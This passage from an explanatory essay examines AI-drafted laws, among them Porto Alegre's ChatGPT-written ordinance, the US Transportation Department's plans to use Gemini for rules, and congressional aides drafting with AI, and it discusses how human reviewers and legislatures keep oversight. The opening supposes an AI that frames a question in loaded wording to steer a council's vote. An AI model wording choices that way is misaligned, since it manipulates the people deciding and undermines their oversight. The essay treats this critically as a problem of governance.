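A veto holder with a long dossier is probably less sensitive to how a question is worded than a voter is, but neutral wording takes almost no effort. If the AI asks whether the council wants to secure the town's water supply, a member who votes no seems to oppose a secure water supply. The clerk could instead ask whether the council will permanently flood the valley to build a reservoir of 60 square kilometres or keep the present one of 20.

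### An ordinance that no councillor wrote

In 2023, the council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, approved a bill written by ChatGPT to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had generated it with a 289-character instruction, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). AP's *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance that was secretly written by ChatGPT* (2023) reports that he presented it to his 35 colleagues without changing a word or telling them where it came from.

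Several committees vetted the bill and the council passed it unanimously. Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT* reports that Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role six days after the law took effect. Fox News reported that he said the bill would never have reached a vote if he had revealed this sooner.

This shows that ordinary review can miss an AI author, but not that the councillors missed a fault, because nobody has pointed to a serious one. According to To Vima, Rosário had also deliberately chosen a boring subject that would pass easily. A council might examine a plan to flood a valley much more closely.

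Reading Rosário's 289-character instruction to the AI might have helped the councillors more than learning that an AI was involved. Global Voices reports that the bill included suggestions from the AI, and councillors could have used the instruction to separate what Rosário wanted from what the software had added. In the earlier chatbot experiment, seeing the instructions also helped people more than an AI label did.

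### AI drafting in 2026

Governments have since begun to use AI for texts with higher stakes. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The presenter at a staff demonstration said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. One employee understood that the staff's job would be to proofread, and another recalled that the document Gemini produced at the demonstration seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation.

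Courts can overturn federal rules that don't rest on reasoned decision-making. Former officials warn that this could happen to rules written with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). But a challenger would first have to know that the agency had used AI. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), law professor Bridget Dooling observes that agencies don't acknowledge AI use in specific rules and that readers may not detect it.

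The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Congress has no checks on staff who write with AI, and found an aide using it for amendments to spending bills. The bills still go through the House's legislative lawyers. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report in which an adviser to that office says its lawyers spend longer repairing AI drafts than they would writing the bills themselves. This is one anonymous person's impression, but the office was already busy. It prepared 30,494 bills in the last full Congress, and 58% of its lawyers have less than ten years' service. An official in South Dakota told The Economist (2026) that lawyers, editors and researchers there also still review bills that legislators draft with AI.

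California Assembly member Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would invalidate any law in which AI had replaced human decision-making, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Legislators could still use AI for research and drafting. Krell didn't explain how anyone would determine that a human had not made the decision. Two thirds of each chamber and then the voters would have to approve the amendment.

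The review in these examples was mostly designed for human drafters, who write slowly. If drafting takes 20 minutes and checking takes a month, the checkers will either fall behind or check less. A veto holder can avoid this by limiting how many plans an AI may submit at once.

### Many voters and the power to repeal

A legislature has two strengths that a single veto holder lacks. The first is its number of members. If 101 members each had a 60% chance of being right and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. Real members share briefings and party leaders, so the benefit is smaller, but one person gets none of it.

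The second is that a legislature can usually reverse its decisions. If Porto Alegre's ordinance is badly drafted, the council can amend it after residents have complained and the water company has reported what it cost. That makes it reasonable to pass an ordinary bill after reading only a summary. Legislators passed the Iraq resolution in much the same way, although repealing it could not bring back anyone who had died in the war.
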